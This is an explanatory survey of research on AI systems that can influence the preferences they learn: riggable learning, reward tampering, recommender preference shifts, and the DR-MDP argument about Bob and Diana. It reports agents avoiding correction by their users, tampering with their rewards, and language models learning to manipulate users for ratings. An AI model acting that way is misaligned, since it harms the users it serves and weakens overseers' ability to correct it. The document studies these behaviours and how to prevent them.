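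*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. It first assumes only that the viewer is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that the average reward lost by not always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then predict the best choice well by repeating the viewer's last choice, but can't learn much else. For example, a viewer who watches only thrillers has no regret whether they hate every other genre or like all genres equally.

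The observer can learn more if the viewer makes Boltzmann-style mistakes and their estimates become more accurate over time. Suppose thrillers are really worth 1 point more than comedies, β = 1, and the viewer chooses each genre equally often for the first 100 films, then knows the true values. From then on, they choose thrillers 73% of the time. An observer who counts all the choices and reverses the Boltzmann formula would estimate the difference at 0.89 points after 1,000 films and 0.99 after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this averaging works in general under their assumptions, because later choices eventually outweigh the early ones. When choices also affect what happens next, the method recovers the total value of each action, so the ambiguity from potential shaping remains.

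Their proof assumes that there is one true reward function and that the viewer's estimates approach it. If the viewer had liked both genres equally at first, and the first 100 films had given them a taste for thrillers, the record would look the same. The observer would attribute the early choices to ignorance, even though they accurately expressed what the viewer liked at the time. This mistake matters if we want to know whether the earlier preferences ever had a claim to respect.

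Rawat and Rust point out that rewards, beliefs and the discount factor together involve more unknown numbers than a person's choice probabilities can determine. Alice's kitchen already had four unknown rewards and only two observed probabilities. Adding four beliefs about how likely each order is to lead to a full kitchen, and a discount factor, brings the total to nine unknowns.

Economists often deal with this by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. This would give the wrong answer for the Alice who has heard a false rumour about the grocer. If she ordered three burgers in a row when deliveries were reliable, an observer who knew the value of her other dinners would conclude that the three burgers were worth at least the 13 points she could get from groceries. That would make each burger worth at least 4⅓ points to her, when it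 is actually worth 3.

If the rewards are known, one can instead infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some further restrictions on the form of the servers' beliefs, the researchers could infer how servers thought serve direction affected their chances. It is reasonable to assume that a professional wants to win, but no assumption about what Alice wants for dinner is equally safe, particularly if the question is whether that has changed.

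An AI could also cause the change. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that can replace a person's policy with one that perfectly serves some other reward function, as a very effective advertisement might. The person's behaviour afterwards is compatible with rationally pursuing new preferences, but also with having the same preferences as before and being overridden by the AI. Even if the AI is nearly certain that it would be overriding the person's preferences, it may still gain by interfering, because it can choose new preferences that are so easy to satisfy that a small chance of their being genuine is enough. And if the person was already fallible, the AI can always score higher by turning them into a perfect maximizer of their original reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism doesn't yet include anything like "mental integrity" or "self-determination" that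 would count against this.

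## Systems that can change the preferences they learn, 2019 to 2022

Armstrong and Mindermann imagined an AI that replaces a person's preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy. A system can do this whenever it keeps learning what people want while acting for them. Suppose Alice's assistant asks her every evening what she likes and orders accordingly. Her answers are evidence about her tastes, and they also determine how the assistant is scored. It can raise its score by guessing her tastes better or by getting her to give answers that are easier to satisfy.

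If a person's preferences are merely hard to observe, learning more about the person can only help an AI assistant, but if the assistant can also change those preferences, it can use what it learns to do so. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups designed systems that would have no incentive to change people's preferences.

### Rigging the lesson

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Banking is easy, so a child who wants to be a banker will get 10 points, while one who wants to be a doctor will get 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child gets the most points by asking the mother. The child learns nothing by asking, and has chosen the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

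To define the problem, let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process gives to reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. Let e(h) = Σ P(R | h) × R, summed over the reward functions, so that e(h) is their average. The process is *unriggable* if the expected value of e(h),

Σ P(h | π) × e(h), summed over the histories,

is the same for every policy π, whatever has happened so far. Otherwise it is *riggable*, like the child's.

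A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment μ settle the probabilities of the reward functions, and the agent only finds out which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over the environments.

If the parents always agree but the child doesn't know which career they favor, the process is uninfluenceable whichever parent the child asks. If instead each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, the child can't improve the odds of hearing "banker", so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the right career depends on whom the child asks.

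An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the reward when its opponent wins. The chance that it ends up with a reward for a white win is ½ either way, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

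Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same e(h) for every history, if the set of possible environments can be enlarged. The two processes then lead to the same best behaviour.

The matching process can use odd reward functions. For the child whose parents answer independently, one version uses 1½ × banker − ½ × doctor if both parents would say "banker", and an even mixture if they would disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother can't tell these cases apart, and the two rewards average out to the plain banker reward. The chess player would still lose on purpose under the matching process. Armstrong and colleagues note that one can't tell from the overall reward function an agent maximizes whether its learning process was riggable.

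Riggable processes can make an agent act against every goal it might adopt. If asking the mother loses the child a point under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father yields only 1. In a small simulated grid where each move reduced the reward by 0.1, an agent whose parents would both say "doctor" learned not to ask. It stayed undecided between the careers and went directly to the banker's money. The agent valued this at 4.9, but under the doctor's reward function it scored −0.1 when it could have scored 0.9.

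Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to use the reward function the agent would have learned under some default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximize whatever reward someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so doesn't change what the person would have written.

In the grid, the default was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. When she would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the repaired agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9. If the default had been the father, the same construction would have sent the agent to the doctor's stethoscope. Both versions are uninfluenceable, and the definition gives no reason to believe one parent over the other.

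### Tampering with the reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that can interfere with the process that produces their reward. An agent might rewrite the program that calculates the reward, or influence the human feedback that trains this program (*feedback tampering*). It might also give the program false inputs, as when a self-driving car exploits a GPS bug to appear to have reached its destination.

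In the main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward program initially rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on tiles that change the rewards directly. An ordinary agent uses these tiles to make both objects valuable, then collects everything.

One remedy is to judge every plan by the reward function in force when the agent makes it. If Θₜ is the reward function in force at time t and Sₜ is the state, an agent planning at time k maximizes

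Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), summed over the later times t.

Suppose one burger gives Alice the tastes of the later Alice, who values a burger at 8 instead of 3. If the assistant scores each of three evenings by her tastes that evening, burgers total 3 + 8 + 8 = 19 and groceries total 13, so it has a reason to get her hooked. If it uses today's tastes throughout, burgers total 9 and groceries still total 13, so that reason disappears. But this second rule protects whatever tastes Alice has when the assistant makes its plan. If the assistant had arrived a week later, when she already loved burgers, the same rule would have favoured burgers.

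The agent's behaviour also depends on how it predicts its own future actions. If it expects to follow the new reward function after a correction, it has a reason to prevent the correction, so in the grid it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if it will always follow today's reward function has no such reason, so it passes the user, gets corrected and collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between these designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it, and the earlier Alice would have chosen to protect it.

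These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That is plausible when the reward function is a program, but Alice's tastes also affect the world through what she buys for herself. Everitt and colleagues also assume a fixed intended task, so every change to the reward function either corrects it or corrupts it, whereas a change in a person's preferences may be neither a correction nor a corruption.

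The basic result about current rewards is still in use. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, cites it as a condition that removes an agent's incentive to tamper. It adds that an agent without such a safeguard would treat the people who set and enforce its goals as another part of the environment to shape.

### Incentives that training brings out

A recommender system scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the second possibility. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. The incentive to cause it is *hidden* if the learner does not act on that incentive.

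Making a system short-sighted should hide the incentive to change users' preferences, because a system rewarded only for the next click gains nothing from changing a user to get more clicks later. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an agent's reward depends on its current and previous moves.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
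| defected | −½ | −1 |
| cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but loses one point in the next. A learner that maximizes only its immediate reward should therefore defect, and simple learners did.

The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, even though the reward function hadn't changed. Learners that had cooperated earlier had a better environment, so they scored higher and left more copies. Even without this selection, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It mostly repeated its previous move, so its estimates attributed the benefit of that move to the present one.

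Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site on which users became more interested in any topic the system showed them. Population-based training made the system's predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in systems whose predictions were right more than 60% of the time.

They tried to fix this by rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that none of them would benefit from changes it had made earlier. This mostly worked in the game but not on the news site. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues showed that shortening a system's horizon can remove some incentives to influence people while leaving or creating others.

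Krueger and colleagues did not want to prevent preference changes that happen "naturally", for example through good arguments or evidence. This is sensible, but it requires a view about which changes count as natural.

### Cutting a causal path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its action through that thing to its reward. The paper calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

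The method gives the agent a *path-specific objective*. Let Z be the delicate part of the world and ā a default action. The agent scores each action a by the reward it would bring if Z developed as it would have under ā. The agent's actions can still change Z, but the calculation uses the same value of Z for every action, so the agent gains nothing by changing it.

In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone standing beside a river is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its score as if the person will stay there, so it expects no points from the short way and takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent detects this and takes the short way.

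Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on Krueger's simulated news site, treating users' preferences as delicate. Preferences changed less than with ordinary training, and accuracy barely fell. But preferences still changed, even when recommendations were random, because users grew to like whatever they saw. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unintended effects are also harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove.

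*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility, which supports the method's central idea. Cutting the path therefore rules out intention in this sense, but not side effects.

The method still needs a value for Z, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get one. A designer can predict how people's preferences would develop under a trusted policy, assume a rule for how they develop, or freeze them as they are. Several earlier remedies are special cases. Everitt's rule of using current rewards freezes the reward function, and Armstrong's envelope uses a default policy. Rotating learners among environments is a rougher version of the default-policy approach.

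Each of these choices removes the incentive, but they can lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose Alice would have acquired her taste for burgers by tomorrow even without an assistant. If the designer uses the tastes she has today, groceries score 13 and burgers 9. If the designer uses the tastes she would have developed on her own, burgers score 19 and groceries 13. The assistant has no incentive to change her tastes either way, so the designer can't use the proof to choose between the two.

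Data wouldn't fully settle what her tastes would have been, either. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone can't identify these path-specific effects over more than one time step. Identifying them requires further assumptions, which are easier to justify in a simulator than for a person.

### A recommender with a penalty

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed predicting, before a new recommender is deployed, how it would change its users' preferences. They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check.

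Each simulated user's preference was a direction on a circle, and users engaged more with items that pointed the same way. They chose items by a version of the Boltzmann formula. Their preferences changed because they tended to adopt tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy, while giving some weight to the tastes they already had. The researchers deliberately made users choose less randomly in two regions of the circle, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there.

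To estimate the changes, the researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 records of ten interactions each, which contained only what earlier recommenders had offered and what users had chosen. The network estimated a user's next preferences, and the researchers used the choice formula to turn these into a prediction they could compare with the actual choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they simulated a choice, added it to the user's record and repeated the process. The network did almost as well as a method that was given the exact way preferences changed, even when the choice formula was somewhat wrong. It still needed a formula of this kind to infer preferences from clicks.

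The researchers then had to decide which changes were acceptable. Ideally, they would have compared each user with someone who could see all the content and had full control over how their own preferences developed. No data on such people exist, so they used the preferences that users would develop with a recommender that chose content at random, which they called "natural" preferences. They trained the penalized recommenders to maximize the sum of three scores, which valued users' choices by their preferences at the time, their initial preferences and their natural preferences.

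| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by moving users' tastes far from where they started. Judged by their initial preferences, users' eventual choices had slightly negative value. A long-term recommender with the penalty got about 30% less engagement but did much better on the other two measures.

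These figures come from recommenders trained on the true simulated users. When recommenders were trained on the network's imitation of users instead, the sums were 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without. The network estimated the sum without the penalty at 7.17, so it ranked the two recommenders correctly but made the unpenalized one look much safer than it was.

The ranking depends on how much the initial and "natural" preferences count. Carroll and colleagues gave all three scores equal weight, which they described as hedging their bets about what was valuable. If the scores for initial and natural preferences each had a weight of w, the totals for the long-term recommenders would be 7.49 − 1.17w without the penalty and 5.28 + 10.78w with it. The penalized recommender scores higher only if w is more than about 0.18. That is a fairly small weight, but someone who thought that only present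 preferences mattered would set w to 0 and choose the recommender without the penalty.

In the simulation, the random recommender also shifted users' preferences, but towards the region opposite the one the engagement-seeking recommenders favoured. It therefore isn't neutral either, and a designer who calls this shift natural has decided that users have no complaint about it.

Later experiments found the same danger in language models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that models trained on feedback from simulated users can learn to manipulate those users to get better ratings, and that standard evaluations may miss this manipulation.

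The baseline has fared less well. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues listed "natural" preferences as one of several possible standards, and objected that under this standard an AI gets no credit for improving on how a person would have developed alone. If Alice's assistant taught her to love cooking, and she would never have loved it otherwise, her new pleasure in it would not count in the assistant's favor.

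## The 2024 argument that one model can fit opposite right answers

The methods from 2019 to 2022 needed someone to choose which of a person's preferences should count. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues set out a model in which a designer has to make this choice explicitly, then argued that the model may not contain enough information for the designer to choose correctly.

### A model with several reward functions

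The model is called a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. It has states and actions like an ordinary MDP, and adds a set Θ of *cognitive states*. A cognitive state θ is whatever in a person, at a given time, affects how they evaluate what happens, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). The transitions now cover the person as well as the world:

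T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

is the probability that the world moves to state sₜ₊₁ and the person to cognitive state θₜ₊₁ when the AI takes action aₜ. An order of burgers can therefore change Alice's kitchen, Alice herself, or both.

To turn Alice's four-row table into a DR-MDP, we would add a second reward column for the later Alice, who values a burger at 8, and a rule for when she changes, such as "after any burger". Each column covers every evening, including those when Alice is in the other cognitive state. This matters because people have views about what should happen to them when they feel differently, such as the earlier Alice's request to refuse her unhealthy food. Every dinner therefore has two scores, and the DR-MDP doesn't specify which one to use.

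Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function at a given time as whatever the best available reward-learning method would produce if applied to that person then. The result may include things the method can't separate from preferences, such as hunger or a false belief. They think it would be odd to say that someone's reward function has changed because that person doesn't want a second breakfast, but under their definition, whether it has changed depends on the method.

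The paper also sketches how one might learn all of a person's possible reward functions by studying many people and assuming that any two in the same cognitive state have the same reward function and change in the same ways. The main argument, though, assumes that the designer already knows every reward function and exactly how each action affects θ, so the designer has nothing left to infer from the person's behaviour.

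### When a person's selves disagree about the best policy

A policy is *optimal with respect to θ* if it maximizes

E[ Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], summed over all the steps,

with the same θ used throughout, whatever cognitive state the person is actually in at each step. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach.

Reward functions can differ without causing ambiguity. If Alice could change only by valuing a home-cooked dinner at 7 instead of 6, groceries every night would be the best policy under both reward functions, and the assistant could follow it. But if she might come to value a burger at 8, the DR-MDP is ambiguous, because the earlier and later Alice favour opposite policies over three evenings.

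To choose a policy in an ambiguous case, the designer needs a *notion of optimality*, U(ξ), a rule that scores each complete history ξ of states, cognitive states and actions. The AI then follows the policy with the highest expected score. One such rule scores each evening by Alice's tastes that evening, and another scores every evening by her initial tastes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidates, but they intend their argument about Bob and Diana to apply to any general rule.

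Engineers who want a machine to pursue several goals at once face a similar problem, because combining the goals into a single number takes a value judgement. The problem is more complicated when a person's preferences change, because the AI's policy helps determine which of their possible reward functions they come to have.

### Bob and Diana

Bob uses an AI system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he stays in his natural state or returns to it. The outside world has only one state, so nothing else changes. His rewards for each step are:

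| Action | Natural Bob | Influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob always wants to see it, even when he has gone back to his old self. Over three steps, natural Bob scores "always do nothing" at 30 and "always show" at −300, while influenced Bob scores "always do nothing" at −300 and "always show" at 300. Each has a single best policy and the two policies are opposites, so the DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous.

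The ambiguity depends on the values assigned to each action. If influenced Bob also preferred to be left alone, both versions of Bob would favour the same policy. Carroll and colleagues chose values that seemed plausible as the ratings Bob would give each action if asked in each cognitive state.

Many people will feel that natural Bob should decide. Influenced Bob is pleased with what happened to him, but his approval results from the influence he is judging, so it seems a poor reason to go ahead.

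Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energized, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she is energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired and will object.

Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob under different labels. "Natural" becomes "tired", "influenced" becomes "energized", and "show conspiracy theories" becomes "nudge". Tired Diana values doing nothing at 10 and a nudge at −100, and energized Diana values them at −100 and 100. Yet one could argue that the trainer should nudge Diana, because her energized self better represents what she cares about.

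### Claim 1, step by step

In their Claim 1, Carroll and colleagues say that even if there is exactly one right way to behave in a normatively ambiguous DR-MDP, it may be impossible to identify that behavior from the mathematical structure alone.

1. Once we remove the names, Bob's and Diana's cases have the same structure. Each has one external state, two cognitive states, two actions, the same starting point, the same transitions and the same rewards.
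2. A rule that uses only this structure therefore has the same input in both cases, so it selects the same behaviour in both.
3. Suppose that the right thing to do is to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana.
4. If the rule selects doing nothing, it is wrong about Diana. If it selects influence, it is wrong about Bob.

A rule that rates both actions equally still fails, because it permits the wrong action in each case. A rule that chooses by coin toss also fails, because it will be wrong about half the time in each case.

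The argument applies to more than rules that sum rewards. A rule that also uses which action counts as doing nothing and which cognitive state came first would still treat Bob and Diana alike, because these facts are the same in both cases. So if the right answers are opposite, as supposed, rules that protect a person's original preferences, or the preferences they would have had without the AI, get at least one of the two cases wrong.

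The argument's force depends on its assumption that each case has a right answer, which Carroll and colleagues themselves doubt. They think there may be no single correct way to combine the interests of a person's different selves, so they state Claim 1 conditionally. If no right answer exists, that alone explains why a designer can't read one off the structure.

The assumption that the right answers are opposite seems weaker. Carroll and colleagues adopt it "for the sake of argument". In a table rating the policies in their examples, they mark leaving Bob alone as desirable and showing him conspiracy theories as undesirable. But they mark leaving Diana alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess. They also say the nudge may be paternalistic, since Diana may have good reason to want some peace.

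Someone who thinks an AI should never act against a person's present wishes would leave both Bob and Diana alone at the start. Someone who cares only about total satisfaction at the time would influence both, provided there are at least three steps. Neither would see the pair as a counterexample. However, the claim needs only one convincing pair, and Diana's story can be made more convincing without changing her numbers. If she had hired the trainer last week, when she was energized, because she knew she would resist, many more people would approve of the nudge.

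The remaining premise is that the rule ignores labels. This follows from the words "from the mathematical structure alone", so it is hard to dispute, but it limits what the claim covers. An assistant that can read a conversation knows whether it is about conspiracy theories or exercise. Weighing a person's immediate desires against their long-term wellbeing, as Anthropic asks Claude to do, uses this kind of knowledge, so Claim 1 doesn't show that it must fail.

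### Putting both cases in one environment

Carroll and colleagues also imagine a single environment that starts at random in either Bob's case or Diana's. They write that any choice of U will lead to incorrect behaviour in at least one of the two cases.

Taken literally, this isn't true. Carroll and colleagues define U so that it can depend on anything in the history. If the combined environment has separate states for Bob and Diana, the history records which of them the AI is dealing with. A designer could then write a U that gives one point each time the AI leaves Bob alone or influences Diana. Over three steps, the right behaviour earns 3 points in either case. Leaving both of them alone earns 3 points in Bob's case and none in Diana's, an average of 1.5, and influencing both also averages 1.5. Carroll and colleagues say shortly afterwards that it is easy to write an objective for simple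 examples like these.

Their statement holds if U must give the same score to any two histories that differ only in names. Let u₀ be the score of a history in which the AI always does nothing, and u₁ the score of one in which it always exerts its influence. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected scores are:

| Bob | Diana | Expected U |
|---|---|---|
| leave alone | leave alone | u₀ |
| influence | nudge | u₁ |
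| leave alone | nudge | (u₀ + u₁) / 2 |
| influence | leave alone | (u₀ + u₁) / 2 |

The average of two numbers can't be greater than the larger one, so the behaviour we assumed was right is never the only best policy. It ties for best if u₀ = u₁, but then so does every other policy in the table, including the one that gets both cases wrong.

An objective can therefore get both cases right, but only if it uses information beyond the structure. In the U that awards points for leaving Bob alone and nudging Diana, the designer has supplied the whole answer. The calculation also shows that two sets of names aren't enough unless the designer gives some label a meaning that affects the score.

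Carroll and colleagues worry that, in practice, nobody can do this by hand for a system that operates in an open-ended setting. Almost anything a social media platform shows people will influence them a little. Its designer would have to decide whether the system should encourage, discourage or leave alone each person's interest in particular hobbies, travel destinations and political parties. There are too many such cases to list, so the designer would have to choose a general rule and hope it also works in cases nobody thought of. That seems right, but it is a judgement about how hard the task is, and Claim 1 doesn't prove that a general rule that uses labels would fail.

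Carroll and colleagues used stronger wording in an abstract on the conference's website than in the published abstract. On the website, they wrote that the current approach to alignment leaves these questions undetermined, "making it ill-posed". In the published abstract, they said that a straightforward solution may not exist. Claim 1 supports calling the problem ill-posed if the designer may use only the formal structure. The published wording is safer if the designer may also use what is known about Bob and Diana.

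Researchers on fairness in machine learning have made a similar distinction. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls a property of a predictor *oblivious* if it depends only on the joint distribution of the prediction, the true outcome and membership of a protected group. Anyone with those statistics can check such a property without knowing what the prediction is for. The paper cites other researchers who argue that a sound notion of fairness has to be specific to the task. They base theirs on a measure of how similar two individuals are, which someone has to supply, as with U.

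### Why economists have wanted rules that ignore labels

Some economists have argued for the very property that causes the trouble with Bob and Diana. They call a rule for ranking social outcomes *welfarist* if it uses only information about how well off each person would be. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, allowed the rule to use other information as well, such as whether the press is free or whether someone works hard. They then proved that the rule must ignore all of it if it satisfies three axioms:

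- *Unlimited domain.* The rule gives a ranking for every possible combination of well-being and other information.
- *Pareto indifference.* If every person is equally well off in two outcomes, the rule ranks those outcomes as equally good.
- *Binary independence.* The ranking of two outcomes depends only on information about those two.

Blackorby and colleagues intended their axioms for the members of a society, but we can also apply them to the selves of one person. Suppose someone might face both Bob's choice and Diana's, and that an earlier and a later self rate the outcomes over three steps as follows.

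| Outcome | Earlier self | Later self |
|---|---|---|
| no conspiracy theories | 30 | −300 |
| conspiracy theories | −300 | 300 |
| no nudges | 30 | −300 |
| nudges | −300 | 300 |

Each self rates "no conspiracy theories" the same as "no nudges", and "conspiracy theories" the same as "nudges", so Pareto indifference makes the two outcomes in each pair equally good. If it is better for this person to see no conspiracy theories, it must also be better to receive no nudges. Binary independence then extends the result to situations where only one of the choices comes up.

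Anyone who wants to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana has to reject either an axiom or the numbers. The obvious axiom to reject is Pareto indifference, on the ground that it matters how a person came to like an outcome, not just how much they like it. Blackorby and colleagues defend Pareto indifference by arguing that if one outcome is better than another, it must be better for at least one person. Otherwise we might recommend changes that benefit nobody. This argument has some force for selves too, because if both selves rate the nudges and the conspiracy theories the same, it is hard to say for whom the nudges are better.

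One can reject the numbers by denying that they measure well-being. Blackorby and colleagues discuss the economist Amartya Sen's criticism that people in bad circumstances may learn to want little, like Elster's fox. They respond that a welfarist should use an account of well-being that requires people to be fully informed and possibly autonomous, so it may differ from what people say they prefer. On such an account, influenced Bob's 100 might be wrong. His case would then no longer match Diana's, and the same rule could leave him alone and nudge her. But someone has to decide what counts as informed and autonomous before anyone can fill in the table.

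### Putting the cognitive state into the state

Another response is that the problem comes from modelling the person separately from the world. Alice's tastes are a fact about the world, just like the contents of her fridge, so we could include θ in the state and use a single reward function that depends on it.

Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible once someone has chosen U. For any U in a DR-MDP, there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies (Theorem 2). In their construction, each state contains the whole history so far. The reward is 0 at every step except the last, where it equals U(ξ) for the completed history.

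With three steps, Bob's case has one history at the start, two after the first action, four after the second and eight complete ones. If U is the total reward under natural Bob's reward function, the history in which the AI always does nothing earns 30 at the end, and the one in which it always shows him conspiracy theories earns −300. If U is the total under influenced Bob's reward function, the same histories earn −300 and 300. Each version is a valid MDP with a single, unchanging reward function, but their best policies are opposites. The theorem applies to either U, so it can't help the designer choose between them.

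This construction can be enormous. With 30 steps, there would be more than a billion complete histories. It can be much smaller for some choices of U. For example, if each step's score depends only on the person's reward function at that step, adding the current θ to the state is enough.

Even in that simple version, the designer chooses a U by deciding to score every step by the person's reward function at the time. The choice is easy to miss, which makes the version tempting. Under this scoring rule, showing Bob conspiracy theories three times earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone earns 30, so the AI converts him. Carroll and colleagues also point out that each step has a cognitive state before it and another after it, and that the rule uses only the first, for no stated reason. Someone who finds the result unacceptable has to score the steps differently, which also means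 choosing a U.

### Is the model incomplete?

One could also object that the DR-MDP leaves out everything that makes Bob's case different from Diana's. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on this omission, but reply that in practice it will be very hard to include everything morally relevant and to get people to report it as rewards. This is a fair point about practice, but whether the objection succeeds in principle depends on what the DR-MDP leaves out.

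Some of the missing information is about ordinary consequences, such as whether Bob loses his friends or Diana sleeps better. A designer could add these as states of the world with their own rewards and transitions, and the two structures would then differ. Much of our confidence about the two cases may come from these consequences. We can test this by imagining that Bob keeps all his friends and that the exercise does nothing for Diana's health. Some people would then lose interest in nudging Diana, but probably fewer would become willing to let the system convert Bob.

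The model also leaves out how the change happens, such as whether the AI deceived the person or whether the person had asked for its help. Suppose the designer adds a mark to the state that is 1 if the AI used deception and 0 if it didn't, so that Bob's case has a 1 and Diana's has a 0. If the mark affects no transition or reward, it is only a name, and a structural rule would still treat the two cases alike because it ignores names.

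The mark matters only if U or the person's reward functions depend on it. If U depends on it, the designer has decided that deception counts against a change, and how heavily. That is a normative assumption, even if almost everyone would agree with it.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that a richer model might let each reward function evaluate the change from one reward function to another, which their model can express only indirectly. The person would then supply the information through those evaluations. This would capture more of what people care about, but a person's selves can disagree about the change too. Natural Bob may be horrified that someone could deceive him into new beliefs, while influenced Bob may be grateful for the influence. The designer would know more about their disagreement but would still have to decide whose view of the change should count.

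The same applies to separating beliefs from preferences. *Constructive Alignment* proposes a model that keeps separate records of the world, the person's preferences and the person's beliefs, and also distinguishes the AI's action from the way it presents information. Such a model could show that Bob has acquired new beliefs about the world while Diana has mainly gained energy. Carroll and colleagues agree that beliefs are worth modelling separately, but add that the designer would still have to choose a U, perhaps one that scores each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. *Constructive Alignment* handles influence by restricting which policies an AI may follow. One restriction uses a number, which someone has to set, to limit how much conflict the AI may cause between layers of a person's preferences, such as short-term wants and lasting values.

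A similar problem comes up with real data. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports that some participants considered fewer features of each case in later sessions. It argues that one might want an AI to ignore this change if the aim is to follow the judgements people make when they consider all the information. But if the later decisions reflect well-formed preferences, the AI should follow them. The choices alone may look the same either way, so whoever trains the AI needs to know why the participants changed and must decide which reasons for changing are good.

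### Would the true rewards be different?

The two cases match only because Carroll and colleagues gave Bob and Diana the same numbers. Correct measurements might give them different ones. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is a disaster for Bob and a nudge is a minor annoyance for Diana, natural Bob's number should be much lower than tired Diana's, instead of both being −100.

Without a common scale for different selves, however, we should expect the match. Each self in these examples has only two rewards, one for each action. We can multiply a self's rewards by any positive number, or add a constant to them, without changing which policies it prefers. Natural Bob's 10 and −100 therefore represent only his preference for being left alone, and 1 and 0 would represent it equally well. For any person whose first self would rather be left alone and whose second self would rather be influenced,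 we can rescale the rewards to equal Bob's. Every conflict with this simple structure then has the same model, whether a cult is recruiting a member or a friend is dragging someone out for a walk.

The objection therefore depends on the comparisons between selves, and between people, that Harsanyi thought possible. Carroll and colleagues try not to take a side on whether they are possible. They note that even genuine reward functions might happen to be the same in two cases that call for opposite behaviour, especially if such comparisons are meaningless.

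Suppose we can make the comparisons. A defender of scoring each step by the person's current reward function could then say that natural Bob's dislike is too weak, and that the system would leave him alone if it were strong enough. Let his reward for seeing conspiracy theories be −r. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H, while always showing them earns −r + 100(H − 1). The system will leave him alone only if r is at least 90H − 100.

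| Steps | Smallest r that protects natural Bob |
|---|---|
| 3 | 170 |
| 30 | 2,600 |
| 365 | 32,750 |

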